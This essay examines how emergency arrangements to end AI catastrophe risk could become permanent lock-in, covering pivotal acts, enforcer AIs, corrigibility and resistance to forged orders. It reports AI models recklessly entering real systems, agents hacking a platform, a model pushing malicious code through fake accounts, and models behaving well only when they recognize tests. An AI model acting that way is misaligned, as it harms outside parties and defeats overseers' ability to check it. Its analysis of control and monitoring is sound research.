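# Ending the risk of AI catastrophe without making the remedy permanent

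## Why ending an emergency may require a lasting arrangement

Advanced AI may one day let a state, a company or a small group cause a global catastrophe, and an AI system acting against its makers' wishes might cause one too. The *acute risk period* is the time during which some actor could cause such a catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. Some proposals would end this period with a *pivotal act*, a single large action that usually relies on powerful AI. Others would have states monitor AI development for decades. Each is a *stabilizing arrangement*, which is any action, institution or AI system intended to end the acute risk period and keep it ended.

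The hard part is keeping the emergency from returning. An arrangement that can stop every dangerous project in every country can probably also stop people who later want to end the arrangement, and it might then make one group's power or values permanent. *Lock-in* is an event after which some important feature of the long-run future is very unlikely to change. *Entrenchment* is the process by which an arrangement becomes harder to change or end, whether or not anyone intended it. An arrangement is *reversible* if people can change or end it in practice, through a legitimate process and without more harm than they could bear. A right to withdraw does not make an arrangement reversible if using that right would ruin any country that tried.

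### The arithmetic of survival

A temporary halt to the dangerous projects, whether for a few years or a lifetime, is the obvious way to avoid a permanent remedy, but it fails if the danger comes back once the halt ends.

Suppose for simplicity that the chance of a civilization-ending catastrophe is the same in every century, and call it r. Civilization then has a 1 − r chance of surviving one century and a (1 − r)^n chance of surviving n centuries.

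| Risk per century | 1 century | 10 centuries | 100 centuries | 1,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically nil |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If an emergency measure reduced a 10% risk per century to zero for one century and then lapsed, the chance of surviving ten centuries would rise from 35% to 39%, because the risk would return for the other nine. A five-year pause would barely change the figure.

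The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, reaches the same result in units of value. If each century of human life is worth v and the risk per century stays at r forever, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r, which is 4v at a risk of 20% and nearly 1,000v at 0.1%. Eliminating the risk for this century alone adds exactly v, whatever r is. This is because a higher r means more danger to remove now but a smaller expected future after this century, and these effects cancel.

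In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term *existential security* for what would suffice, a state in which existential risk "is low and stays low". Aird (2020), in *What is existential security*, collects Ord's passages on the idea. In Ord's example, if the risk stays at 1% a century, humanity can expect to last about another hundred centuries. If it starts at 1% but shrinks by a tenth every century (to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the risks of all future centuries add up to only 10%, so the chance of never suffering such a catastrophe is better than 90%. Aird points out that a steady risk would also suffice if it were small enough. A risk of one in 100 trillion a year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

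Ord counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and unrecoverable collapse, so r should include the danger that a stabilizing arrangement will itself become a permanent tyranny. If a global agency abolished every other existential risk but had a 1% chance each century of turning into an inescapable dictatorship, humanity would still face the risk shown on the middle line of the table.

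The arithmetic also does not require any single institution to last. The risk has to stay low, but a series of shorter arrangements could keep it low if each took over before the previous one failed. Ord also hopes for work that lowers the risk in many centuries at once, such as a better understanding of the dangers, and thinks the number of new man-made dangers may be limited.

### Will the risk ever fall?

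Existential security is a goal that humanity may never reach. The *time of perils* hypothesis, which many writers trace to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will reach lasting safety if it survives. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, separate two claims within this hypothesis. Few people dispute the first, that the risk is higher now than it used to be. The second, that the risk will later fall steeply and permanently, is much more contentious. The long-term danger depends heavily on whether that fall happens. Ord puts the risk for this century at one in six, and if that figure held for every century, the chance of catastrophe within a thousand years would be 84%.

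Thorstad doubts that existential risk will drop sharply after a perilous period. He first calculates that the drop would have to come soon and be almost complete for work on existential risk to have enormous value. He considers an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, when the risk is 20% a century. If the perilous period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% a century, the action is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the period lasts ten centuries, the action is worth 2.8 centuries. If it lasts fifty, the action is worth a tenth of a century, even if the later risk is only 0.01%.

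Thorstad then asks what would end the period of high risk. Sagan and Ord appeal to growing wisdom, but Thorstad finds that their account lacks detail. This wisdom might include greater unity among nations. But if a country with a twentieth of the world's people began acting for everyone, it would be acting for only twenty times as many people, and Thorstad thinks risk would have to fall by a factor orders of magnitude larger. He takes Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model more seriously. In that model, societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, but the danger comes from consumption, whereas the dangers people fear most come from technology. And if destructive technology is why we think the risk is high now, more powerful technology is a reason to expect a higher risk later. This idea is close to Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis".

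Thorstad sets aside, as too large for his article, the argument that AI might end the perils by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage every risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, grants that suppressing the risks for a while is not enough, but suggests that a benign superintelligent "singleton", a single AI at the top of the world order, might suppress them permanently. It considers five or ten per cent a reasonable probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

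Jebari and Adler instead expect a political solution. They think a world system of governance will emerge within a century or two, and argue that it would make great-power war less likely, slow arms races and make it easier to cooperate against shared dangers. They concede that it is hard to predict how much this would reduce the risk. They also consider only the risk of extinction, so a world government that kept humanity alive under permanent tyranny would meet their standard. Some forms of world governance would avoid concentrating power. Jebari and Adler discuss the political scientist Daniel Deudney's proposal to require several separate authorities to agree before weapons of mass destruction could be used, without creating a world state.

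Wisdom and wealth, the gentler means of reducing the risk, look too weak to do so. World governance or an AI singleton might be strong enough, but either could become permanent. None of this shows that the risk will fall.

### What it means for something to be locked in

Ord defines lock-in as happening when key aspects of a civilization's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) decline to use this definition in *AGI and Lock-in* because it requires specifying who would be able to make the change. For example, AI guards might be physically able to repeal a law but designed never to want to. If nobody else could change the law, whether it is "almost impossible to change" would depend on whether the guards count.

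They define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have any real chance afterwards. The probabilities are those that an imaginary observer who had watched millions of similar civilizations would assign, and they may differ greatly from those assigned by people living through the event. Human extinction counts as lock-in under this definition, and so does the launch of many independent expeditions to the stars if global coordination then becomes permanently impossible.

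The three authors admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's current idea of a good society from the settled view of a society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely, though still able, to change its mind.

This omission is serious when judging a stabilizing arrangement. Suppose everyone endorses a ban on slavery, and an informed observer would bet on its lasting for millions of years. The ban is locked in on the predictive definition, even though any parliament could repeal it. A hated dictatorship that may well collapse in a war of succession is not locked in, even though nobody can lawfully end it. A forecast that an arrangement will last is therefore not by itself an objection to it. We also have to ask whether people could end it if they came to want to, which is closer to Ord's question, and specify which people.

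Lock-in need not happen at a single moment either, since it may come about through gradual entrenchment. Finnveden and colleagues describe how a dominant group might first secure a few decades of stability, then extend it to a few hundred years as it grows surer of its values.

### The lock-in paradox

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill worries most about *value lock-in*, an event that makes one value system or set of value systems persist for an extremely long time. If the dominant values of the eighteenth century had been locked in, slavery would still exist. MacAskill therefore wants humanity to keep its options open, ideally through a "long reflection", a safe period in which people debate what a good future would be.

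But MacAskill argues that openness needs protection, because if nobody interferes, the ideologies that produce the most military power and try to eliminate their competitors will suppress the rest. He describes a "lock-in paradox", in which we need to "lock in some institutions and ideas" in order "to prevent a ..." (p. 101 of his book, quoted in Persson and Savulescu 2024, *On the prospects of longtermism*). His examples include certain forms of free speech and international rules that stop any single country from becoming too populous.

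*On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (Schliesser, 2023) quotes MacAskill on a second benefit of openly ruling out value lock-in. In his view, if everyone can see that nobody will permanently set the world's values, nobody has to race to do it first, and people are less tempted to skimp on precautions against a takeover by AGI (AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do).

Critics have raised opposite objections to the paradox. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) objects that a central power strong enough to protect a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, is itself a likely cause of lock-in, and that MacAskill does not consider this danger in the regulations he favours. Persson and Savulescu fear that the guardian would be too weak, because MacAskill would lock in tolerance, which lets in intolerant views until one of them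 wins. Neither objection rules out a guardian of intermediate strength, but together they leave only a narrow range that would avoid both dangers.

Another objection concerns legitimacy. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, observes that openness is itself a contested value and that later generations may regret it, while still judging it the prudent choice. Schliesser goes further, writing that MacAskill and his movement presume to act as humanity's partial legislator without consent from the living, let alone from future generations. He adds that welcoming a plurality of exploratory values is different from tolerating people who are closed-minded and intend to stay that way. The objection applies to even the most modest stabilizing arrangement, because somebody has to set it up before most of the people it binds exist.

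As a partial solution, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This would help only if people can keep some parts of an arrangement fixed while others change.

### Four things that might last

At least four parts of a stabilizing arrangement might endure. The arrangement includes a prohibition, such as a ban on building a certain kind of AI system. It has a body to enforce the prohibition, which might be an inspectorate, an army or an AI system. It has a rule for making decisions, such as requiring a two-thirds vote to amend the ban. It may also include a set of values, meaning a view of what a good society is. People who fear "lock-in" often have the values in mind, while advocates of an arrangement may be asking only for the prohibition.

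A prohibition can outlast the institution that enforces it, the procedure for amending it, and its founders' values. In an invented case, two great powers, both secular and devoted to economic growth, forbid anyone in 2040, including themselves, to build an AI system that can design new plagues. A joint inspectorate enforces the ban, and both governments must sign any amendment. By 2340, after a bribery scandal, a council of forty states has replaced the inspectorate, and amendments require a two-thirds vote instead of the two signatures. Most people now belong to religious orders that consider economic growth a vice. The ban is still in force, but the orders keep it because they hold life sacred, whereas the founders wanted it because plagues are bad for prosperity.

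Still, the ban in the invented case has not been neutral. A sect that considered building the forbidden machines a sacred duty would have lived under other people's law the whole time. The ban has also always had an enforcer. Whoever enforces it must be able to search laboratories and overrule governments, and a body with those powers can try to keep itself in office, rewrite the voting rule and eventually decide which values may spread. In the invented case, ordinary human failings prevented this, because the inspectors took bribes and the founders grew old and died. AI enforcers might not take bribes or die of old age, so those limits might not apply to them.

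## How AI could make an arrangement permanent, or keep it open to correction

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could remove human failings like those in the invented plague ban one by one, until an institution could pursue almost any goal for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Their argument requires only AGI as capable as people, given time to work out how to make it stable.

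Both a tyrant and an *enforcer AI* (an AI system that carries out monitoring or enforcement for a stabilizing arrangement) could use every technique in the argument.

### Storing a goal

Founders who write a constitution record only a little of what they want, so later readers have to guess how they would have treated a case nobody foresaw. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible, which records too little for us to know what its writers would have thought about dilemmas that new technologies raise. An AI system could question the founders at length about borderline cases and keep enough information about them to predict their answers to later ones. If whole-brain emulation (running a human brain as software) ever works, the institution could store the founders' minds and consult them directly. The institution's goal could be nearly anything, such as taking all major decisions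 democratically, enforcing a ban on certain weapons, or keeping up reverence for one religion.

The AI systems must also act on the goal once they have it. Getting AI systems to do what their makers intend is the *alignment problem*, which nobody has solved. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution without serious rivals would face an easier version of it, partly because human-level systems would be enough. The institution could forbid competing AI, so its own systems could be slow and inefficient, and it could spend heavily on understanding each one. The systems would also only need to match the founders' goals approximately. For example, a system enforcing a weapons ban could misjudge unusual cases and still be acceptable if it stopped every flagrant violation and seldom disturbed ordinary life. If alignment fails, they think misaligned AI systems would probably end up in charge, rather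 than ordinary politics resuming.

### Copies, votes and shared mistakes

Computers can copy data exactly, so the institution can compare copies of its goal and repair any that differ. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupt in any year, independently of the others, and that every year the institution overwrites all the copies with the version most of them hold. With three copies, the goal is lost only if at least two become corrupt in the same year. The chance of this in any year is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five copies, at least three must become corrupt, and the yearly chance falls to about 0.001%. Over a million years, five copies would still be nearly certain to fail, but eleven would have only about a 0.04% chance of failing.

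Engineers can protect data more efficiently than by plain copying. The noisy-channel theorem, a basic result of information theory, shows that long messages can be stored with an arbitrarily small chance of error using only a small constant factor of extra storage. The institution can protect computation in a similar way, by splitting a calculation into parts, running each part on several machines and passing on the most common answer. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that a calculation with w steps would then take about w log w steps, which is manageable even for enormous calculations. Keeping copies in distant places protects against earthquakes and fires, because the institution can replace a lost copy from the surviving ones.

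This arithmetic assumes that the copies fail independently. Finnveden and colleagues think that is fair for small hardware faults but not for larger interference, such as a meteor strike that damages every bit in a computer at once. Keeping the copies far apart solves that problem, but it doesn't protect against a fault that every copy shares, such as a flaw in their common design or a forged instruction that they all accept. In the last column of this table, one in ten of each copy's failures comes from such a shared cause.

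| Number of copies | Yearly chance that a majority fails, with independent failures | Yearly chance if a tenth of each copy's failures strike all copies together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |
| 11 | 0.00000004% | 0.10% |

In the last column, having more than five copies makes almost no difference. The institution would fail once in a thousand years on average, whether it had five copies or five million.

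AI systems are especially prone to shared mistakes. Copies of one system share a design and training, so a misleading argument that persuades one of them will probably persuade the rest and produce a unanimous vote. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) mentions a recent case in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those agents were not voting, so the case does not directly test majority rule, but it does show that many AI agents can go wrong together. Finnveden and colleagues propose giving the voting copies slightly different backgrounds, but claim only that a vote would remove changes that are "effectively random". Systems built on quite different designs might share fewer flaws, though the institution would then have to align and test every design.

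### Staff who do not die or rebel

Authoritarian regimes often change course when a leader dies, though it is unclear how much this matters. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would have held power for only four more years without ageing. In democracies, new generations of voters gradually replace older ones and bring different views. AI systems need not age, and an assassin would have to destroy every copy of one.

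A coup can succeed because essential supporters, such as the army, launch it or let it happen. If aligned AI systems ran the army, the police and the administration, nobody in those jobs would have a motive to do either. A rebellion can also succeed despite the supporters' opposition if the rebels are strong enough, but a regime with a large enough lead in power could rule that out. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, adds that rulers have so far had very limited ability to monitor their societies, and that technology has already greatly increased that ability.

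Founders who fear betrayal will welcome this, but human staff who are able to betray an arrangement can also refuse to serve it if its aims are bad. An arrangement that replaces its inspectors and soldiers with AI loses both possibilities, unless its designers find another way to make refusal possible.

### Learning without drifting

Error correction guarantees that a program runs as written, but not that its goals stay the same. An AI system that acts in the world has to learn, and learning might change its goals. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, which experience can alter. If the values of AI systems are similar, they could change even when the program is perfectly preserved.

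Finnveden and colleagues propose several remedies. The institution could frequently reset its AI systems to a thoroughly tested version. For jobs that need long experience, such as research, a supervisor that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each new idea or design. For the most serious decisions, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original system, give them the evidence in different orders and let them discuss it. If their verdicts depended on the order, something irrelevant would be influencing them. It would also be a warning sign if a less informed copy, after hearing a fair summary, was confident that a decision broke a rule the copy had never wanted anyone to break.

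A very cautious institution could choose a safe, mediocre option whenever a case is unresolved, and keep the troublesome argument away from its systems in future. At the extreme, it would stop all philosophy, or even all technological progress.

These remedies depend on good tests, and a system that can recognize a test may behave well only while the test lasts. Finnveden and colleagues reply that testers at least as capable as the system would notice whatever gives the test away. Some situations would be impossible to simulate, so in those the institution would need to supervise the system and use tools to examine its internal computations. They think it more likely than not that a patient institution could eventually build AGI that it could largely understand with such tools. They also warn that repeated resets might be gravely wrong if AI systems can be harmed.

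### Holding off rivals

Conquest has ended many states that were meant to last, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted twelve years. The strongest claims in *AGI and Lock-in* therefore concern a "dominant institution", one that has uncontested military and economic power and wants to keep it. Such an institution could assign an AI system to watch every person. In 2022, renting eight advanced AI chips cost about $10 an hour. Together, the chips probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain, and Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to keep falling.

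They doubt that anyone would need to go so far. The institution would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or a force strong enough to challenge it, and from settling space outside its control. It would probably not need to censor ideas, since people outside the government could not threaten it. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do more damage in a centralized world than in a divided one.

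Finnveden and colleagues observe that any civilization that wanted to survive would have to maintain surveillance against weapons capable of worldwide destruction. An arrangement built only for safety could therefore end up with much of the equipment it would need to make itself permanent, even if its founders did not want it to last forever.

### How likely this is, and how it could happen gradually

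Finnveden and colleagues call their arguments about preserving information and preventing outside disruption "solid". They are less sure that AI systems can be made to serve the institution's goals and keep serving them. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they also have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They are most confident about a civilization that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could accept complete stagnation. Setting aside an encounter with aliens, they think it is more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

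These figures are about what is feasible. *AGI and Lock-in* discusses only briefly whether anyone would do it. Perhaps almost nobody would want an institution whose goal they could not later change.

But stability can build up gradually, without the founders choosing permanence at the start. Finnveden and colleagues note that a group could begin before it had the technology for total stability, and without thinking about the far future. AGI could speed up technological change and shifts in power so much that leaders would need a more stable world just to keep their positions and stay safe for the rest of their lives. They might set up central enforcement of international agreements, or continuous vetting of the AI systems that governments rely on. Most of the effort would go into setting up such a system, so making it last a hundred times longer might take little more.

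Karnofsky describes a ratchet that works over longer periods. A society that rejects lock-in can keep reconsidering, whereas a society that wants lock-in might need only a few years to make it indefinite. A series of small extensions could therefore make an arrangement permanent, just as one deliberate decision could. To notice this in time, people would have to ask at every extension whether they could still end the arrangement, rather than wait for someone to propose making it permanent.

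### Objections from competition, learning and moral progress

*MacAskill on Value Lock-In* responds to MacAskill's book, but most of Hanson's objections also apply here. He argues that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not die either, but its values often change too, and it "consistently rots". He also argues that immortality does not let anyone take over the world, since it is easy to imagine many immortals competing with one another. Hanson sees many good reasons to doubt that AGI will keep its values in a separate module that learning cannot change, as some people expect.

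Finnveden and colleagues can accept most of this. They propose resets and supervision because values may not sit in a separate module, and they do not rely on immortality alone. Software usually stops working because the machines and programs around it change, so an institution could keep testing its systems against those changes or, with great effort, prevent them. But permanence then looks less like writing a file to disk and much more like endless maintenance, which an institution can neglect.

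Competition is a bigger obstacle to making an arrangement permanent. Hanson doubts that one AI project would suddenly outgrow everyone else, and without that he sees no route to a single power imposing its values everywhere. Karnofsky agrees that competition between societies is the source of change least likely to disappear, but suggests some ways it could end. The first developer of advanced AI might turn a lead of a few months into the equivalent of centuries of scientific progress. The great powers might divide up the galaxy and commit themselves to staying out of each other's territory. Settlements in space might also be much easier to defend than to attack. Karnofsky says he is far from confident about all this.

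A treaty matters more than any of these possibilities for a stabilizing arrangement. The strongest version of the claim in *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to create and arm the institution, so it doesn't require a sudden takeover. Doubts about a lone AI seizing control are therefore little reassurance about an inspectorate that the great powers set up together.

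AI systems have to learn new facts to apply an old goal in a new world, and what they learn may change their judgements. Finnveden and colleagues concede that it depends on the goal whether such a change is a proper response to the facts or a corruption. Comparing copies of a system will not reveal a flaw in reasoning that they all share. The institution could protect itself against drift by refusing to consider unfamiliar arguments, but it would then be less able to discover its own mistakes.

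Moral reflection might also lead institutions with very different starting values to converge, if they thought hard enough and some form of moral realism is true (the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks). Finnveden and colleagues admit that their claim would then be false for every institution willing to think that hard, because only one set of values would be stable. It could still hold for institutions that refused. Convergence therefore offers hope only to people whose rulers or enforcer AIs allow reflection.

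### Using the same tools to protect a rule for change

Founders could use this machinery to protect an amendment procedure instead of a policy. The enforcer AI's goal would be to keep that procedure working and enforce whatever restrictions it had most recently produced. Copies and error correction would preserve the procedure, resets would undo any tendency in the AI systems to favour one outcome, and surveillance would stop anyone from overthrowing the procedure by force. Only endorsed sources of change, such as voting, could then alter the institution. Finnveden and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that a dominant institution could probably prevent revolutions while still letting the population vote to change the system.

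AI could even make an agreement easier to reach. Two governments that distrust each other's future leaders might jointly design AI systems to carry out a compromise, including its rules for amendment, and give those systems the power to enforce it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI could solve commitment problems this way, although they call the idea speculative.

However, the tools cannot detect whether a change is legitimate. The yearly comparison will erase a change made to two of the eleven copies and preserve one made to all eleven, whether it came from a hacker or a parliament. In the stored data, a lawful amendment looks the same as an attack that reached every copy, so protection depends on who can submit a change and what checks it must pass.

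Resets raise a similar issue, because after each amendment somebody has to update the tested version to which the AI systems return, or the next reset will restore the old law. Whoever can edit that version controls every enforcer. Finnveden and colleagues warn that their methods for preventing drift can also block changes that come from reflection and learning, which they hope many institutions would welcome. Designers would have to make an exception for such changes, and attackers would then try to exploit it.

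Relying on one channel for change is also dangerous. A corrupt election commission cannot rule voters forever if they can still, in practice, strike, disobey or rebel as well as amend the constitution. But if the enforcer AI has made strikes, disobedience and rebellion impossible, voters can reverse the arrangement only through the ballot, which a corrupt commission could rig.

### What an enforcer AI would have to do

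AI researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets its overseers correct it or shut it down. An enforcer AI would have to meet a stricter standard: obeying authorized corrections, refusing unauthorized ones, and telling the two apart for as long as the arrangement lasted.

Obedience is difficult because the AI enforcer may have spent a century preventing what people now want to permit. Suppose it predicts that repealing the plague ban will kill millions. If its goal is to prevent plagues, it has a reason to resist, perhaps by finding fault with the ballots or frightening voters. It will instead report the danger to whoever asks and then stop enforcing the ban if its goal is to carry out the amendment procedure faithfully. The founders might want that obedience in general but regret it if the prediction proved correct.

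The enforcer also needs to refuse forged orders, because anyone who wanted the forbidden technology could get it by impersonating the authorities. If the enforcer faces one serious forged order a year and accepts one forgery in a hundred, it has a 63% chance of obeying at least one within a century. To bring that chance below 1%, it would have to accept fewer than about one in 10,000. Obeying a forged order is a form of *wrongful release*, ending the arrangement while the danger remains or at the demand of someone with no right to end it. A stricter enforcer would accept fewer forgeries but reject more genuine orders. That would lead to *wrongful retention*, keeping the arrangement when it is no longer needed or has turned out to be bad. People could repeat a genuine order after a mistaken refusal, as long as the enforcer did not treat their persistence as evidence of an attack.

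Telling authorized people from impostors gets harder with time. The plague ban required both governments to sign any amendment. Suppose that in 2150 one of the two countries splits, and each half claims the right to sign for the old country. In the other country, a general seizes the capital and wins a referendum held under armed guard. The enforcer then receives an amendment signed by the general and one of the halves.

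A secret digital key would give a quick answer, but it would identify only whoever held it, and people can steal or lose keys. A rule of succession, under which each government names the next, would handle ordinary elections but not the split, and the general might claim to have satisfied it. The enforcer could instead judge who is legitimate. Finnveden and colleagues suggest something like this for unclear cases. They would start a stored AI "judge" from scratch and ask it to apply the original goal. But a judge familiar only with the politics of 2040 would need a briefing on the next 110 years of history, and its writers might decide the result. As a partial remedy, Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving different copies different briefings and letting the copies comment on how to brief the others.

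They lean towards having one central source interpret a complex goal, because it is easier to check that an AI system follows the interpreter than that it shares the goal. They acknowledge the danger of a single point of failure and suggest that several interpreters could settle their differences before anyone acts. But in 2150 these interpreters would be choosing the government of the arrangement, a power the original plan gave to the two countries.

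### How far the AI systems of 2026 are from this standard

Nobody has tested an AI system in a job like this. The closest evidence is about simpler questions, such as whether companies can trust their models not to cause serious harm while doing ordinary work.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic rated the danger from misaligned models in high-stakes settings "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic listed several ways the new rating might be wrong. Its models might recognize tests more often than it believes, their behaviour might change suddenly as they become more capable, and some kinds of misalignment might appear only in circumstances its tests did not cover.

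METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

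An enforcer AI able to stop every dangerous project in the world would probably also be able to cause a catastrophe, so limited capability cannot be a reason to trust it. The case for trusting it would have to rest on evidence about its goals and on the safeguards around it. METR found that part of Anthropic's case weak.

An AI system can misjudge its own situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models entered outside organizations' real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.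 The tests ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, so they are a poor guide to how often released models would do the same.

The company's earlier account of the cause was less clear. According to a critic's list reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration error rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later withdrew the statement.

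An enforcer AI could make the same kind of mistake with much higher stakes. Its instructions would describe a world with certain governments and lawful signatures, and that description would slowly become false. The AI would have to notice the change and respond cautiously, even if everything was in order according to its original instructions.

The incidents also show how hard it is to check AI behaviour at scale. Anthropic first ran an AI-driven search of about 141,000 test records and found three of the four cases. The search had missed a set of records, and the company found the fourth case only after looking through them in August. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case of similar severity. Human inspectors could never have read that many records, so AI supervision helped here, but it failed the first time.

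Better behaviour in tests is not conclusive either. In a separate exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, newer Claude models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the newer models noticed that they were being tested. An institution that resets its enforcers to a tested version needs to know which explanation is right, because it may be repeatedly restoring a version that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether more capable AI systems would try to weaken human control or take over.

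None of this refutes *AGI and Lock-in*, which concerns what a rich institution could eventually achieve. The paper assumes that the institution has already suppressed its rivals and can spend as long as it likes making its AI systems reliable. A stabilizing arrangement that began in an emergency would have neither advantage. Its founders would have to trust enforcer AIs before anyone could show that they accepted the right corrections, or else keep people in the important posts and accept the bribery and succession struggles that come with them. Those human weaknesses would make the protection less secure but would also leave later generations more ways to end the arrangement.

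## Stopping the danger first and deciding the future later

A small group that cannot yet trust an AI system with a permanent job could follow a two-stage plan. The group would first use a powerful but limited system to carry out one narrow act that removes the immediate danger. In the interim that followed, nobody could destroy the world with AI, and nobody would make choices that bind the distant future. Those choices would eventually be made through a better process that does not favour the group's own views.

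The plan comes largely from Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. Some former advocates of the plan doubt that anyone will learn to align such an AI system in time, and they now favour international agreements to ban dangerous technology. But any stabilizing arrangement, including one set up by treaty, could postpone the larger choices, so it still matters whether postponement works.

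### What makes an act pivotal

Yudkowsky defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition comes from *Pivotal act*, an article on Arbital, a website where he and others explained ideas about AI alignment. Researchers once used related terms for disasters too, but since late 2021 they have used "pivotal" only for good events that secure a win or make one much more likely.

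The article compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red if they turn out well and black if they are fatal, and the other cards are lesser AI systems. The dealing continues until an ace comes up. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. One that raised it from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal, because the game would go on much as before. Curing cancer would not be pivotal either, because it would not change the deck.

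The definition is deliberately strict. Someone who studies unemployment among truck drivers might argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries race to build AI. People could use a chain like this to claim that almost any project has some effect on the fate of the world, so the definition excludes such claims.

Delay alone is not a pivotal act either. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* criticizes people for stretching the term to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter there grants that a delay could count if it came with a plan for using the time. If the plan needs six years, a six-year delay is enough. Otherwise, the group must be able to extend the delay for as long as the plan takes. By this standard, a group that could disable its rivals but had no plan for what to do next would not have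 a pivotal act.

### An AI system that takes orders

The AI system in the first stage would be a *task-directed AGI*, which follows a series of human orders, each limited in scope. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "genie" and contrasts it with a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons why a genie might be easier to make safe. It can stop and ask its users what they meant. It needs only enough power for the task, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Its users also have less to explain. Telling an AI system how to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard, but easier than giving it a complete account of what people value. The article claims only that this turns an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one.

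In the discussion below the article, a critic disputes even that gain, objecting that a genie would have to consult people about every medium- or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. The critic also suspects that any system able to follow instructions safely could predict what its users would say, so asking them would be mostly pointless. A defender replies that a cautious genie could make a burrito without predicting what humanity would think, in the long run, of AI systems making burritos. The defender thinks there is a more than 50% chance that a sovereign is much harder to build than a genie.

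The drawback of a genie is that its users face temptation for as long as they can give it orders, because they could ask for something else on any day. A sovereign's makers face temptation mainly while they are building it, before they have any special power.

The argument for a genie also depends on its tasks ending, but keeping the world safe is an ongoing task. Suppose the users order it to give them the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future, while disturbing the world as little as possible. The genie finishes its task when it delivers that ability. After that, the users either exercise the ability themselves for decades or tell the AI system to do so. In the second case they have an enforcer AI with a permanent job, which is what they were trying to avoid.

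### The acts people have in mind

Arbital describes the candidates only broadly. A limited AI system might prevent anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence, ideally for a limited time and with acceptable collateral damage. It might enhance human intelligence until the best minds were clearly smarter than anyone alive today. It might also design nanotechnology that led to one of the other acts. The article counts a world government with a powerful monitoring regime as a borderline case.

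Some advocates prefer a plan that would not require attacking anyone, in which a limited AI system would develop whole-brain emulation. In Arbital's example, fifty emulated researchers would run at 10,000 times normal speed, experiencing about 27 years in a day and doing 500,000 person-years of work in a year. They would use that time to try to solve alignment properly and build a second AI system, which could then help with the lasting choices or make them itself.

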